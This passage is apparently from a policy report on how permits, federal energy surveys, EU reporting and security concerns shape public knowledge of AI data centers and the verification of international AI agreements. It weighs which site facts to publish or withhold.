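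Sealing permits would make some data centers, such as Amazon's, much harder to measure. Amazon's standard buildings can each house tens of thousands of chips, but they have no obvious cooling fans outside, and the cooling model does not currently cover them. New Carlisle probably uses this design, since the researchers recognized the Mississippi buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Without permits, outsiders would have to rely on grid filings and the company's announcements. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips need more power, which would reduce this problem over time.

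Losing access to permits would hurt a government's forecast of the country's compute in three years more than its estimate of compute today. A permit application may describe a building months or years before work begins, when satellite images can't yet show it. Chinese sites suggest that without permits, the remaining evidence would mostly be cleared land, press reports and notices that arrive near completion.

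Dates would also become less exact. High-resolution images of Abilene showed the second building unfinished on September 26, 2025 and finished by January 15, 2026. The state filing narrowed that range to a likely date in late December. But filings give planned dates, and the fourth building missed its planned date by about two months, so the best estimates use both filings and images.

Permits are often free online, while a recent high-resolution satellite image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars and takes training to read. A national government or a large company could buy images to replace some of the information it lost, but a residents' group in a place like Beaver Dam usually could not.

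A state could withhold a data center's floor plans but publish its address, owner, number of buildings, total generator capacity and planned dates. For most sites, Epoch AI could do much of its work with those details. In Tucker County, West Virginia, the company blacked out its turbines' configuration, but the published totals for fuel and emissions were enough for a rough estimate of the compute the plant could support.

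## The federal energy survey and other official counts

No American agency publishes a list of data centers like Epoch AI's, and even the national figures for their electricity use are estimates. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculate them from equipment shipments, each device's typical power use and simulations of cooling. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centers could use 11.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. The share in 2023 was about 4.4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). This kind of model gives a national total but doesn't show which sites make it up. In November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy,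 proposed to ask the operators directly.

### From electricity bills to a survey

Complaints about electricity bills helped bring about the survey. In Oklahoma, bills were one of opponents' main concerns and the subject of legislation, according to OK Energy Today's *Government begins survey on data center power use* (2026). Utilities usually pay for new lines and power plants first and recover the cost through everyone's rates. Households therefore want to know how much of the new equipment is for a data center, but often can't find out.

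Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, began investigating how data centers affect utility bills in December 2025. In March 2026, she and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked the EIA for a mandatory annual survey. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Warren's office, connects the request to the secrecy local residents had met, including confidential utility contracts and the NDAs that landowners and officials sign.

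The EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies on March 25, the date of the senators' letter, so it had clearly planned them before the letter arrived. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, and asked each to report on at least one site. Companies in the two states got an online questionnaire, while those around Washington, DC, got interviews.

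The senators did obtain a public commitment. On April 9, the EIA (2026) replied that it planned to develop a mandatory survey after evaluating the pilots. It aimed to finish the pilots, including a second round in at least three more states, by September 30, 2026, but gave no date for the mandatory survey. Warren's office described the commitment in a way that could suggest the mandatory survey would come by September 30.

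The EIA had reasons to go slowly. It studied 50 data center buildings in 2018 and concluded that it could not publish reliable statistics without a good list of data centers and the industry's cooperation (*2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results*, 2021). In early 2024, it ordered cryptocurrency mine operators to answer an emergency survey. An industry group and a mining company sued, and a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. The EIA agreed to drop it and destroy the answers it had already received. Pilots and a public comment period take longer than an emergency survey, but they make a similar lawsuit harder to win.

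### What the EIA has proposed

The national survey has not begun. On November 27, 2026, the EIA published its plan for Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, and it will take comments until January 26, 2027. After a second comment period, the White House budget office has to approve the form, so the survey probably can't start before spring 2027. The first answers would cover the previous year.

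The survey would go to every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. The EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend 12,200 hours a year on it in total, at a cost of about $1.16 million, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). That is less than nine hours and about $830 per respondent. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

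It is less clear whether companies will have to answer. The EIA promised a mandatory survey in its letter, but Voltgrid News found nothing in the November notice about whether filing is compulsory. A voluntary survey would be much less useful. Meta fought a subpoena for its demand projections in Louisiana and seems unlikely to volunteer similar figures elsewhere.

The notice also doesn't list the questions, and it describes the subject only as energy use and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". For now, the pilots are the best guide to what the survey will ask. They covered annual electricity use, floor area, year of construction, type of data center, cooling, power usage effectiveness and "server metrics". They also covered on-site generation, such as the turbines at Colossus, which grid filings can miss.

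"Server metrics" could mean anything from the number of servers to how busy they are. The EIA could produce the first official US total of AI servers if it counted them separately, but it has not committed to doing so. National averages for power usage effectiveness would provide a rough check on the ratios Epoch AI assumes, although an annual average is normally lower than a peak.

The EIA plans to keep each site's answers confidential and publish only aggregates. It would collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which lets an agency use them only for statistics and so keeps them from other parts of the government as well as from the public. Companies have less reason to lie when nobody can use their answers against them. But a federal official outside the EIA, like a resident of Beaver Dam, could not learn from the survey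 how much power one campus uses.

The EIA has for years published the owner, location and capacity of grid-connected power plants of 1 MW or more. A data center's power use reveals more about its owner's commercial plans than a power plant's capacity does. That justifies some extra protection, but it does not clearly justify leaving a campus that uses a gigawatt out of public statistics when a 1 MW solar farm is listed by name.

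Some people want the EIA to collect or publish more data. According to *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, estimates of the energy used by a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. The group wants Congress to require reports that separate IT equipment from cooling, and training from inference. Local records have never separated training from inference.

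Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October 2026. It would have the EIA publish the ownership, energy use and water use of existing and proposed data centers, and whether their owners had signed NDAs with public officials. Companies that failed to report could pay up to $1 million a day, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). The bill would make public much of the information that residents in Wisconsin had to sue for. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes by then.

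### Counting through utilities and grid operators

Congress has already approved a different count, under which utilities would have to report separately the electricity they sell to data centers, as Edwards (2026) explains in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. The requirement is in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which mainly speeds up permits for energy projects and also offers local governments technical advice on data centers. The House passed the bill 249–176 on December 1, 2026, and President Trump had promised to sign it, according to Blum (2026) in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*.

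This could reveal more about individual sites than the EIA's own survey. Utilities already report their sales to homes, businesses and industry on Form EIA-861, and the EIA publishes the figures for each utility. According to 商傳媒, the act adds computing sites to that form. If the EIA publishes the new category the same way, a small utility with one large data center would in effect disclose that site's consumption. Annual sales of 1.5 million megawatt-hours, for example, would mean an average load of about 170 MW. In Northern Virginia, where one utility may serve many data centers, the total would reveal little about any of them.

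Grid operators have their own reasons to want lists of large power users. In July 2026 PJM proposed a registry of these users, whose supply could be cut during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). According to 商傳媒, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has since approved a requirement that utilities, including those in PJM's region, report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry of large loads. In October the Energy Department told FERC that continuously tracking whether projects enter service or are delayed, scaled down or cancelled would help charge the right customers for new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

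Although none of this is AI policy, a registry that starts at 50 MW would leave out most ordinary server buildings and include nearly every frontier site that uses the grid. It would also be more current than an annual survey, and a grid operator, unlike a statistical agency, needs to identify each customer.

### The European Union's database

Europe collects more site-level data than the United States but publishes only a little more of it. The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, half the proposed American threshold. It exempts those used only for defense or civil protection.

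Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2024, data center operators report each year to a European database. They give each site's name, owner, operator and location, its floor area and installed IT power, and its energy and water use. They also report waste heat, renewable energy and a measure of server capacity.

The public part of the database contains totals for each country and for the whole union, but officials must keep the entries for individual data centers confidential. The directive also requires operators to publish much of this information themselves, except for trade secrets. An outsider therefore has to look site by site and may find that the figures of interest are missing.

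The measure of server capacity is of limited use for tracking compute because it comes from an efficiency test designed for general-purpose processors, and the results can't be reliably converted into H100-equivalents. Operators also don't have to name the AI developers that rent their chips. But European officials do have a list of sites with names and power figures, which is more than the EIA could give another American agency.

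### Cluster reporting under the 2023 executive order

For a short time, the United States had a reporting rule designed for AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry.

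The order's initial threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in one data center with fast connections between them. In 8-bit arithmetic, that converts to:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) = about 50,500 H100-equivalents

New Carlisle now has about 16 times that much. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, the threshold corresponds to roughly 41 MW of IT power, so it would have covered much the same sites as a 50 MW grid registry. But it was set in units of computing, and a fixed threshold in those units covers smaller and smaller buildings as chips improve, while one set in megawatts keeps covering the same buildings as their compute grows.

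Companies that trained models using more than 10^26 operations also had to report, so Commerce could have linked some clusters to the developers that used them.

After a pilot survey, the department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It would have required quarterly reports and raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds, compared with the 1,400 respondents in the EIA's plan. The rule was still only a proposal when President Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

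| What a compute regulator would learn | EIA survey (proposed) | European database | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Nothing about individual sites | Name and location | Location |
| Power | National statistics | Installed IT power and annual energy use | Not required |
| Chips | Possibly national server statistics | General server capacity | Total computing power |
| Owner | Nothing about individual sites | Owner and operator | The company that reports |
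| User | No | No | Developers of the largest models |

The order called for the most useful information for compute governance, but it relied on companies' own declarations. Energy figures would have made those declarations easier to check. If a company declared 50,000 H100-equivalents at a site that used 500 MW, an official would have good reason to ask what the rest of the power was for.

### Disclosure as a condition of grid connection

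A stricter approach would make disclosure a condition of getting electricity. Anyone who wanted a large grid connection would have to name the companies that would own and use the chips, and say whether they planned to train AI models there. Developers would find this harder to avoid than a survey, which they can ignore, or a records request, which they can challenge, because they can't easily build a gigawatt campus without electricity.

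Texas already does a mild version of this. Under a 2025 law, customers that want 75 MW or more must tell the utility whether they have a similar request elsewhere in the state and give details of their backup generators. The law aims to keep duplicate requests from distorting grid plans. New York could ask the same question to find out how much of its nearly 12 GW of requests is real.

The cost of filling in another form is a weak objection, because a buyer of computing equipment that draws 50 MW spends about $1.3 billion on it, based on Epoch AI's price figure. Delay would be a more serious objection if a site could not be connected until officials approved the answers. The rule could avoid that delay by requiring only that the customer file them.

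Secrecy is a stronger objection, since a developer may apply for power while it is still negotiating with tenants, or before it has any. An early answer can also become wrong if the user changes, as happened at Colossus. Requiring the names when the power is switched on, and again whenever the main user changes, would make more sense. The company could file them confidentially with a federal agency, so the utility and its other customers would not need to see them.

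Utilities and FERC understand electrical load, and a utility can verify a customer's megawatts with a meter. Neither could verify a customer's stated plans for its chips, and unverified plans would be close to worthless. The Commerce Department, which controls chip exports and ran the 2023 reporting, is better placed to judge chips and users. A sensible division would have utilities report each large customer's location and load, while Commerce collected the rest.

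FERC could not impose this disclosure rule in most of Texas, including at the Abilene campus, so Congress or the state would have to act there. Tying the rule to grid connections would also give developers another reason to generate their own power. Sites with private gas plants would need the same rule, perhaps attached to their air permits, although xAI ran dozens of turbines without such permits.

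## Security threats and the case for withholding site details

A federal file that matched each large site to its chips and users would help a regulator, but it could also help a thief or saboteur. Residents' records requests raise a milder version of the same problem. Every data center should keep some details from strangers, such as its guards' schedules, but companies and officials may also cite security to withhold records such as water bills.

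### Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

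Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). In the UAE, two of Amazon's three availability zones (groups of data centers meant to fail independently) went offline for more than a day. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banks, payment systems and ride-hailing across the Gulf.

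The lasting damage was worse. At the end of April, Amazon expected the recovery to take several more months, and its status page listed 37 disrupted services (Dawn, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In September it gave up on restoring one of its UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Customers permanently lost data in both countries, though those with copies elsewhere could still recover theirs (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

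A large data center can't move, and much of its cooling and power equipment stands outdoors. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, explains that fences, cameras and controlled entry protect against people on the ground but do little against an attack from the air. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, says many data centers spend 5 percent or less of their construction budget on physical protection, though the association's members sell such protection and have an interest in calling the figure low.

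Frontier compute would be harder to replace than ordinary cloud service. A bank can move its software to another region, but a company that lost a campus like New Carlisle would need to find hundreds of thousands of idle chips. Experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) warned that American data centers could be vulnerable too, and that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to cover wartime losses.

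All this makes a strong case for protecting large sites but a weaker one for hiding them, because secrecy did not help in the Gulf. Iranian media said the attack was meant to reveal what the data centers did for enemy militaries. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the data centers did any military work. They may have done none. *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, in the Cobb County Courier, cites researchers who noted that American military data must stay in the United States or on military bases unless an exception is authorized, and who knew of no such authorization for the Gulf.

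Secrecy about customers may even have added to the danger. The law of war protects a purely civilian data center, but cloud companies don't publish their customers' names or where each customer's work runs, so an enemy can't reliably tell which sites are civilian. Publishing that information might not have stopped Iran, which probably also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and could have done so by attacking any large American data center there.

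Hiding a location seems to work no better against a government. On April 3, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, the campus that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. The video opened with a blurred satellite view and then cut to sharp night footage of the site. Its caption read, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The campus covers about 19 square kilometers of desert, so it is easy to find in satellite images that anyone can buy.

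Burying a data center or spreading its work over several sites protects it in ways that secrecy can't. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the UAE was considering underground data centers by September. This fits with *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), which argues that Iran failed to make the UAE hesitate about AI.

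### Theft, sabotage and insiders

American data centers are much less exposed to foreign drones than those in the Gulf, but they face spies, saboteurs and thieves. The best-known warning came in April 2025 from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, spent a year on their research and visited a large company's data center with former special forces personnel.

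The Harrises concluded that China could spy on or sabotage every leading AI data center, including those under construction, Perrigo reported in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. One attack would cost about $20,000 and could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Repairs could be slow because Chinese factories make many of the critical parts, some of which already have waiting lists of several years. The Harrises also heard of two real incidents. In one, an attacker stole intellectual property from an AI data center. In the other, an attack on a single component failed but could have closed a site for months.

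Outsiders can't check these claims well because the public version names neither the companies nor the methods. OpenAI said the claims about its own security appeared to be outdated. Still, the way Gladstone published is a useful model. The White House received the full report, while the public learned that a serious weakness existed and roughly what it would cost to exploit, but not how to exploit it. A county could handle a campus's security plan the same way.

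The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, consulted 21 experts and similarly concluded in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that new AI data centers are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. The report gives particular attention to the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are easier to protect than ideas because they fill terabytes, so a thief can't memorize them and would find it hard to copy them out unnoticed. But companies probably spend too little on preventing theft because they don't bear all of the harm, which may extend to competitors and national security.

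No security standard exists specifically for AI data centers. IAPS recommends creating one, increasing research funding, setting up a system for companies and governments to share incident reports, and moving away from Chinese suppliers.

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, have also criticized weak defenses. Greg Allen told Perrigo that Chinese attackers are much stronger than the companies defending against them. Sam Zabin said that American officials and companies had put expansion ahead of protection from physical attack, according to Scroll.in. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (November 2026), Rajic urged policymakers to consider protecting the buildings themselves.

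Most local records would be of little use in the thefts that worry IAPS. Someone who wants to copy a model needs access to a network, a supplier or an employee, and knowing a campus's acreage or annual water use doesn't provide that access. Detailed equipment lists are more sensitive, because an attacker could use them to identify which suppliers to approach.

*Securing the Stack* (2026), from the Washington think tank American Security Project, cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders did. Insiders don't need a county's files to learn about a site. Yet no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. Operators also rarely report physical intrusions to the government because they generally don't have to. This is too much secrecy, because officials can't assess threats that companies don't report.

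The report also says that Americans are more likely than foreign governments to physically attack a data center in the United States. This is the best argument for withholding building plans, because a person acting alone may have only the information that is online, while a foreign intelligence service has satellites, hackers and recruits.

But keeping a file from the public doesn't always keep it from a foreign government. Hackers linked to China spent ten months inside the systems of a small-town electric and water utility in Massachusetts. If a utility like that stores a campus's detailed electrical plans, refusing a neighbor's request for them won't stop such hackers from getting them. The data center company should give local offices only the plans they need, and the offices should not keep copies they don't use.

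### Gunfire, threats and closed meetings

Local officials face more immediate danger than most data centers do. On April 6, 2026, someone fired several shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilor who supported a data center in his district. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside but unhurt. The attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers", according to *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home* (Sarnoff, 2026). Police had made no arrest when Mirror Indy reported the council's approval of the project.

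Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* (2026) describes two earlier cases. Amy Drake was a member of the St. Joseph County Council, which had rezoned Amazon's land near New Carlisle. She said that a false emergency call sent police to her family's home in December 2025 while she was at a meeting about a data center. In January, police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a man who had threatened to shoot officials or contractors over another proposal.

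A study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found that grievances were shifting from executives to local officials, the Miami Herald reported. After the Indianapolis shooting, most comments in one Facebook group opposed to data centers approved of it, according to Heatmap News. Online approval is a poor measure of how many people would act, but it gives councils a reason to take threats seriously.

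Some local governments have responded to threats by limiting public participation. In Emporia, Kansas, a developer has proposed a gigawatt data center campus on 1,000 acres of prairie. After officials received death threats, the city held its two August 2026 meetings online and took no public comment at either. At the first, which residents could watch, commissioners voted 5–0 to ask a judge whether residents' petition for a ballot measure against large data centers was legal. In 404 Media's *City That Arrested Person for Clapping at Data Center Meeting* (2026), Lux Claridge, whom police had arrested for clapping at a July meeting, accepts the move online but not the end of public comment.

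Claridge's distinction is a good one because meeting online keeps a gunman away from commissioners, who could still have heard residents by phone or video. Emporia gave out an email address and a phone number for private messages, but other residents can't hear or respond to them.

In Salix, Iowa, a town of about 300 people where Google had been considering 900 acres for a data center, threats hurt the opponents' own cause. The council postponed an August vote on a one-year moratorium after social media posts threatened the city government. The Salix Guardian Alliance, which has raised concerns about the project, condemned the threats and complained that one person had delayed the moratorium, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Northwest Iowa community postpones city council meeting after threats* (2026).

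Grayslake, Illinois, introduced metal detectors and banned bags at its village hall after threats on social media, the Daily Herald reported. These measures cost money and make meetings less welcoming, but residents can still attend.

Officials can also overreact to people who are merely angry. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports at least 37 arrests of data center opponents in 2026, most of them for peaceful conduct. One was a farmer in Oklahoma who spoke for a few seconds longer than allowed. An opinion column in The Blaze describes a bulletin in which Philadelphia police warned that extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centers but acknowledged that authorities had no specific information about a plan to do so.

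Withholding a campus's details would not have protected Gibson, because the attacker needed only his position and address. Secrecy might even increase opponents' anger, since it is already one of their main complaints. Keeping officials' home addresses out of public records would do more for their safety.

### A Texas privacy law that covers data centers

Texas withholds some data center water records under a law unrelated to security. The television station KSAT asked the San Antonio Water System for three years of water records for 36 data centers in Bexar County. The utility refused to release data from after it introduced smart meters around 2023, which covered most of the request.

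Diego Bernal, the state representative who wrote the law, said he meant to keep families' water data away from payday lenders. Asked whether the utility was reading the law as he intended, Bernal answered "Absolutely not", according to KSAT's *Texas law shields San Antonio-area data center water usage from public records* (2026). The utility replied that the state attorney general had ruled in February 2026, in a case from Corpus Christi, that the law also covers commercial accounts. Bernal believes utilities could already release the records. But after that ruling, a utility has little reason to risk releasing them, so the legislature probably needs to amend the law.

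The law makes sense for households because frequent meter readings can show when a family is at home. Frequent readings from a data center might show when its computers are busiest, but an annual total would not. The legislature could keep the protection for detailed readings and require utilities to publish annual totals for large commercial customers.

The Texas Tribune (2026) suggests asking for combined figures, which utilities are more willing to release. A total for 36 data centers would help a water planner in San Antonio, but a neighbor couldn't use it to learn how much water the nearest one uses.

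Other sources don't provide the missing information. Legislators learned in June that fewer than a third of data center companies had answered a voluntary state survey about their water use. At a hearing that month, an official confirmed that nobody regulates how much groundwater a data center pumps in some parts of Texas (Texas Public Radio, 2026), so there may be no record to request in those places. Governor Greg Abbott has since announced a moratorium on data centers until regulators audit every project, including its water and power use. The audits could give residents what KSAT asked for, but only if the state publishes results for each site.

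Exemptions written for security are usually narrower. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the application of the open meetings law*, a 2025 bill, deals with cybersecurity measures and critical infrastructure such as substations and dams. FERC, the federal energy regulator, protects engineering details that could help someone plan an attack on the energy system, but its rule does not cover information that gives only a facility's general location. People with a legitimate need can request the protected details if they sign an NDA. A rule for data centers could likewise leave general locations public and allow access to protected details under an NDA.

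### Which facts to publish

Disclosing most of what residents want to know adds little security risk. A campus's location is obvious to anyone who drives past. Its total power and annual water use indicate its size, which is also visible from outside. The owner's name is slightly more sensitive, because Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened American technology companies by name. But a large company can rarely hide its ownership for long, and residents need to know who is responsible for the noise and the taxes.

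| Fact | Value to an attacker | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Location and site boundary | Low | Public |
| Owner | Low | Public |
| Total power and annual water use | Low | Public |
| Generators' number, capacity and emissions | Low to moderate | Public |
| Main user of the chips | Moderate | Federal government, and usually the public |
| Number of chips and their current use | Moderate to high | Federal government |
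| Floor plans | High | Building inspectors and the fire department |
| Layout of critical power and cooling equipment | High | Inspectors and the utility |
| Guard arrangements and access controls | High | The operator and a few police or federal officials |

It is difficult to decide whether to disclose a data center's main user. Knowing that a site serves a leading AI developer could help a spy choose where to look, but companies often announce their data center deals themselves. A reasonable default would be to publish the user's name unless a federal agency finds a specific danger in doing so, such as revealing secret military work.

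Whether to disclose turbine details is also hard to decide. Opponents in Tucker County wanted the make and number of a power plant's turbines to check its pollution estimates. An attacker might learn something from these, but probably much less than from the plant's control systems or wiring. The state could publish the make and number and withhold the rest. If it had a good reason to withhold the make as well, it could show it to the opponents' engineer under an NDA, as Louisiana's utility regulators can do with confidential evidence.

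Security is an especially weak reason for secrecy before a project is approved, because the site has no servers to sabotage or models to steal. Yet this is when companies ask for the broadest NDAs, like the one in Beaver Dam that covered the project's existence. Early notice might help an attacker trying to tamper with equipment before it is installed, but they would also need to know the suppliers, which a zoning notice doesn't list.

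To protect the most sensitive facts, councils need a way to vote on a project without reading its security plan. Few county officials have federal security clearances, and getting one can take months. A qualified reviewer could read the plan and tell the council in public whether it meets a standard. Until someone writes the standard that IAPS recommends, the reviewer could offer only a personal opinion. Firefighters are an exception because they may have to enter the building, so they need its floor plan even without clearances.

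Harmless facts can become more dangerous when combined. At New Carlisle, a street name linked an unnamed grid customer to Amazon. That revealed the owner to the public and did little harm. A campus's total power and its generator capacity are each reasonable to publish, but together they suggest how much of the site would keep running in a blackout. One site's equipment list may reveal little, but lists from fifty sites could show that many depend on the same factory. IAPS wants the Commerce Department to map these supply chains, which would be useful, but the finished map should stay confidential.

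This argument can justify hiding anything, since any fact might reveal something sensitive when combined with others. An agency that withholds a record on these grounds should have to say which other facts it would be combined with and, in general terms, what they would reveal together. It should also check whether the combination is already public. Epoch AI lists the location, power, owner and likely user of many of the largest sites, so withholding those facts from a county website would mostly inconvenience residents.

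Someone also needs to review the records together, because the utility, the grid operator and the air regulator each publish their own documents and none is responsible for what they show in combination. A state office could review all the filings for a large campus and ask for changes that leave the useful figures public. For example, PJM's slides could omit the list of circuit breakers and still give the size, place and date of a grid request.

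### Building on federal or military land

The federal government could avoid many of these disputes by putting data centers on its own land. In the summer of 2026, the Bureau of Land Management approved one on public land within Boulder City, Nevada. According to *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers* (Hoplamazian, 2026), the bureau acted without asking residents and without an environmental assessment of that particular project. The city council voted unanimously to appeal.

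Boulder City lost most of its say over the project but will still have to provide emergency services and some utilities. A city spokesperson said that residents had become more outspoken against data centers since the approval and that the city was preparing its own rules. Representative Dina Titus asked Nevada's governor to halt state tax breaks for data centers on federal land until legislators could review them. A state can still make such a project more expensive by withholding tax breaks, even if a city can't refuse to rezone the site.

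The Energy and Defense Departments have also begun working with companies to build data centers at federal sites. Military bases already have guards and controlled entry, and the government could write security requirements into the lease. But a base is a lawful target in wartime, so a company that puts its chips there may find it harder to claim the protection that civilian buildings have.

Moving to federal land would also change who can see the records. State public-records laws don't apply to federal agencies, so residents would have to use the federal Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified material and confidential business information. Some local evidence would probably remain, such as a utility's request for new lines, but there would be no rezoning file and perhaps no public hearing. The federal government could learn more than it does now because, as the landlord, it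 could require a company to report its chips and their users, which no county in these cases has done.

This would improve national tracking, but the public would have less evidence for checking the government's claims. That loss matters more when the government also wants the data center built quickly. The Army Corps of Engineers has let some data center developers skip a public notice period for water permits, and the Environmental Protection Agency has proposed letting construction begin before a site has its air permit.

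There is little sign so far that federal help has sped up construction. Ben Schifman of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Hoplamazian that local zoning, state and local permits, grid connections and supply problems usually matter more than federal permits. Of these obstacles, building on federal land entirely removes only local zoning. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI saw no clear acceleration after Trump's orders, although the largest data centers were already doubling in computing capacity every seven months.

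The government could use federal land for its security advantages and still consult the people nearby. Before signing a lease, an agency could publish the site's owner and its power and water use, and hold a hearing on them, while keeping guard arrangements and floor plans secret. The administration's stated aim was to build faster, so security doesn't appear to be why the Bureau of Land Management left Boulder City's residents out.

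## Verifying AI agreements with the help of local records

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Researchers have described in some detail how governments could verify such an agreement, mostly by using inspectors, special hardware and intelligence agencies. Permits, grid requests and deeds could play a smaller part, mainly in finding data centers that a government hasn't declared.

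### Three proposals

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want to check rules on large-scale AI, which they define as work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. Organizations would declare which large clusters they own and what they do with them, down to the models, data and code. Six largely independent layers would then test those declarations:

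- Security features inside AI chips would log what the chips do.
- Network taps would copy a sample of the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors would measure the chips' power use, and trusted computers would rerun parts of the declared work.
- Whistleblower programs would encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies would look for violations on their own.

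Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. The three layers that rely on staff and spies could start soon, but the three technical layers still need a lot of research before they could withstand a determined government.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) catalogs methods for locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't part of a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. To locate chips, owners would register them, and inspectors would count them and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think a registry and inspections could be ready within a year if governments wanted them. They don't settle on a minimum cluster size, but warn that even clusters of about 5,000 chips may matter.

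The third proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a full draft treaty. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

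Each country would have 120 days to hand over a register of these clusters, with their locations, chip types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could monitor declared sites continuously. A country that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

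### Checking how companies use declared sites

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. Three concern declared sites: whether a company did the work it reported, whether that work followed the rules, and whether the same chips also did unreported work. The fourth is whether anyone has a large undeclared cluster. A cheater will look for the weakest part, so a strong check on declared sites achieves little if hiding a second site is easy.

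Local records contain almost no information about how a company uses a declared site. To check a reported training run, for example, an inspector could rerun a short stretch of the training on trusted computers, starting from a saved copy of the partly trained model, and see whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy. The inspector would need the company's code and data, which no county has.

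Another method limits the connections between chips. When many chips train a model together, they must constantly exchange large updates, while answering questions in text requires much less communication. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code.

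An electricity meter for a whole campus is far too coarse for inspectors to detect unreported work by comparing the site's power use with what its declared work needs. Five percent of New Carlisle's compute is about 41,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Weather or cooling could easily change the campus's electricity use by a similar share. Baker and colleagues therefore want sensors much closer to the chips, perhaps one for each.

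### Finding undeclared sites

Local records are more useful for finding undeclared sites, at least when the sites are large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the main tasks in enforcing an AI agreement and finds that the search for hidden sites is the first to fail as sites get smaller. Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller ones start to look like ordinary buildings.

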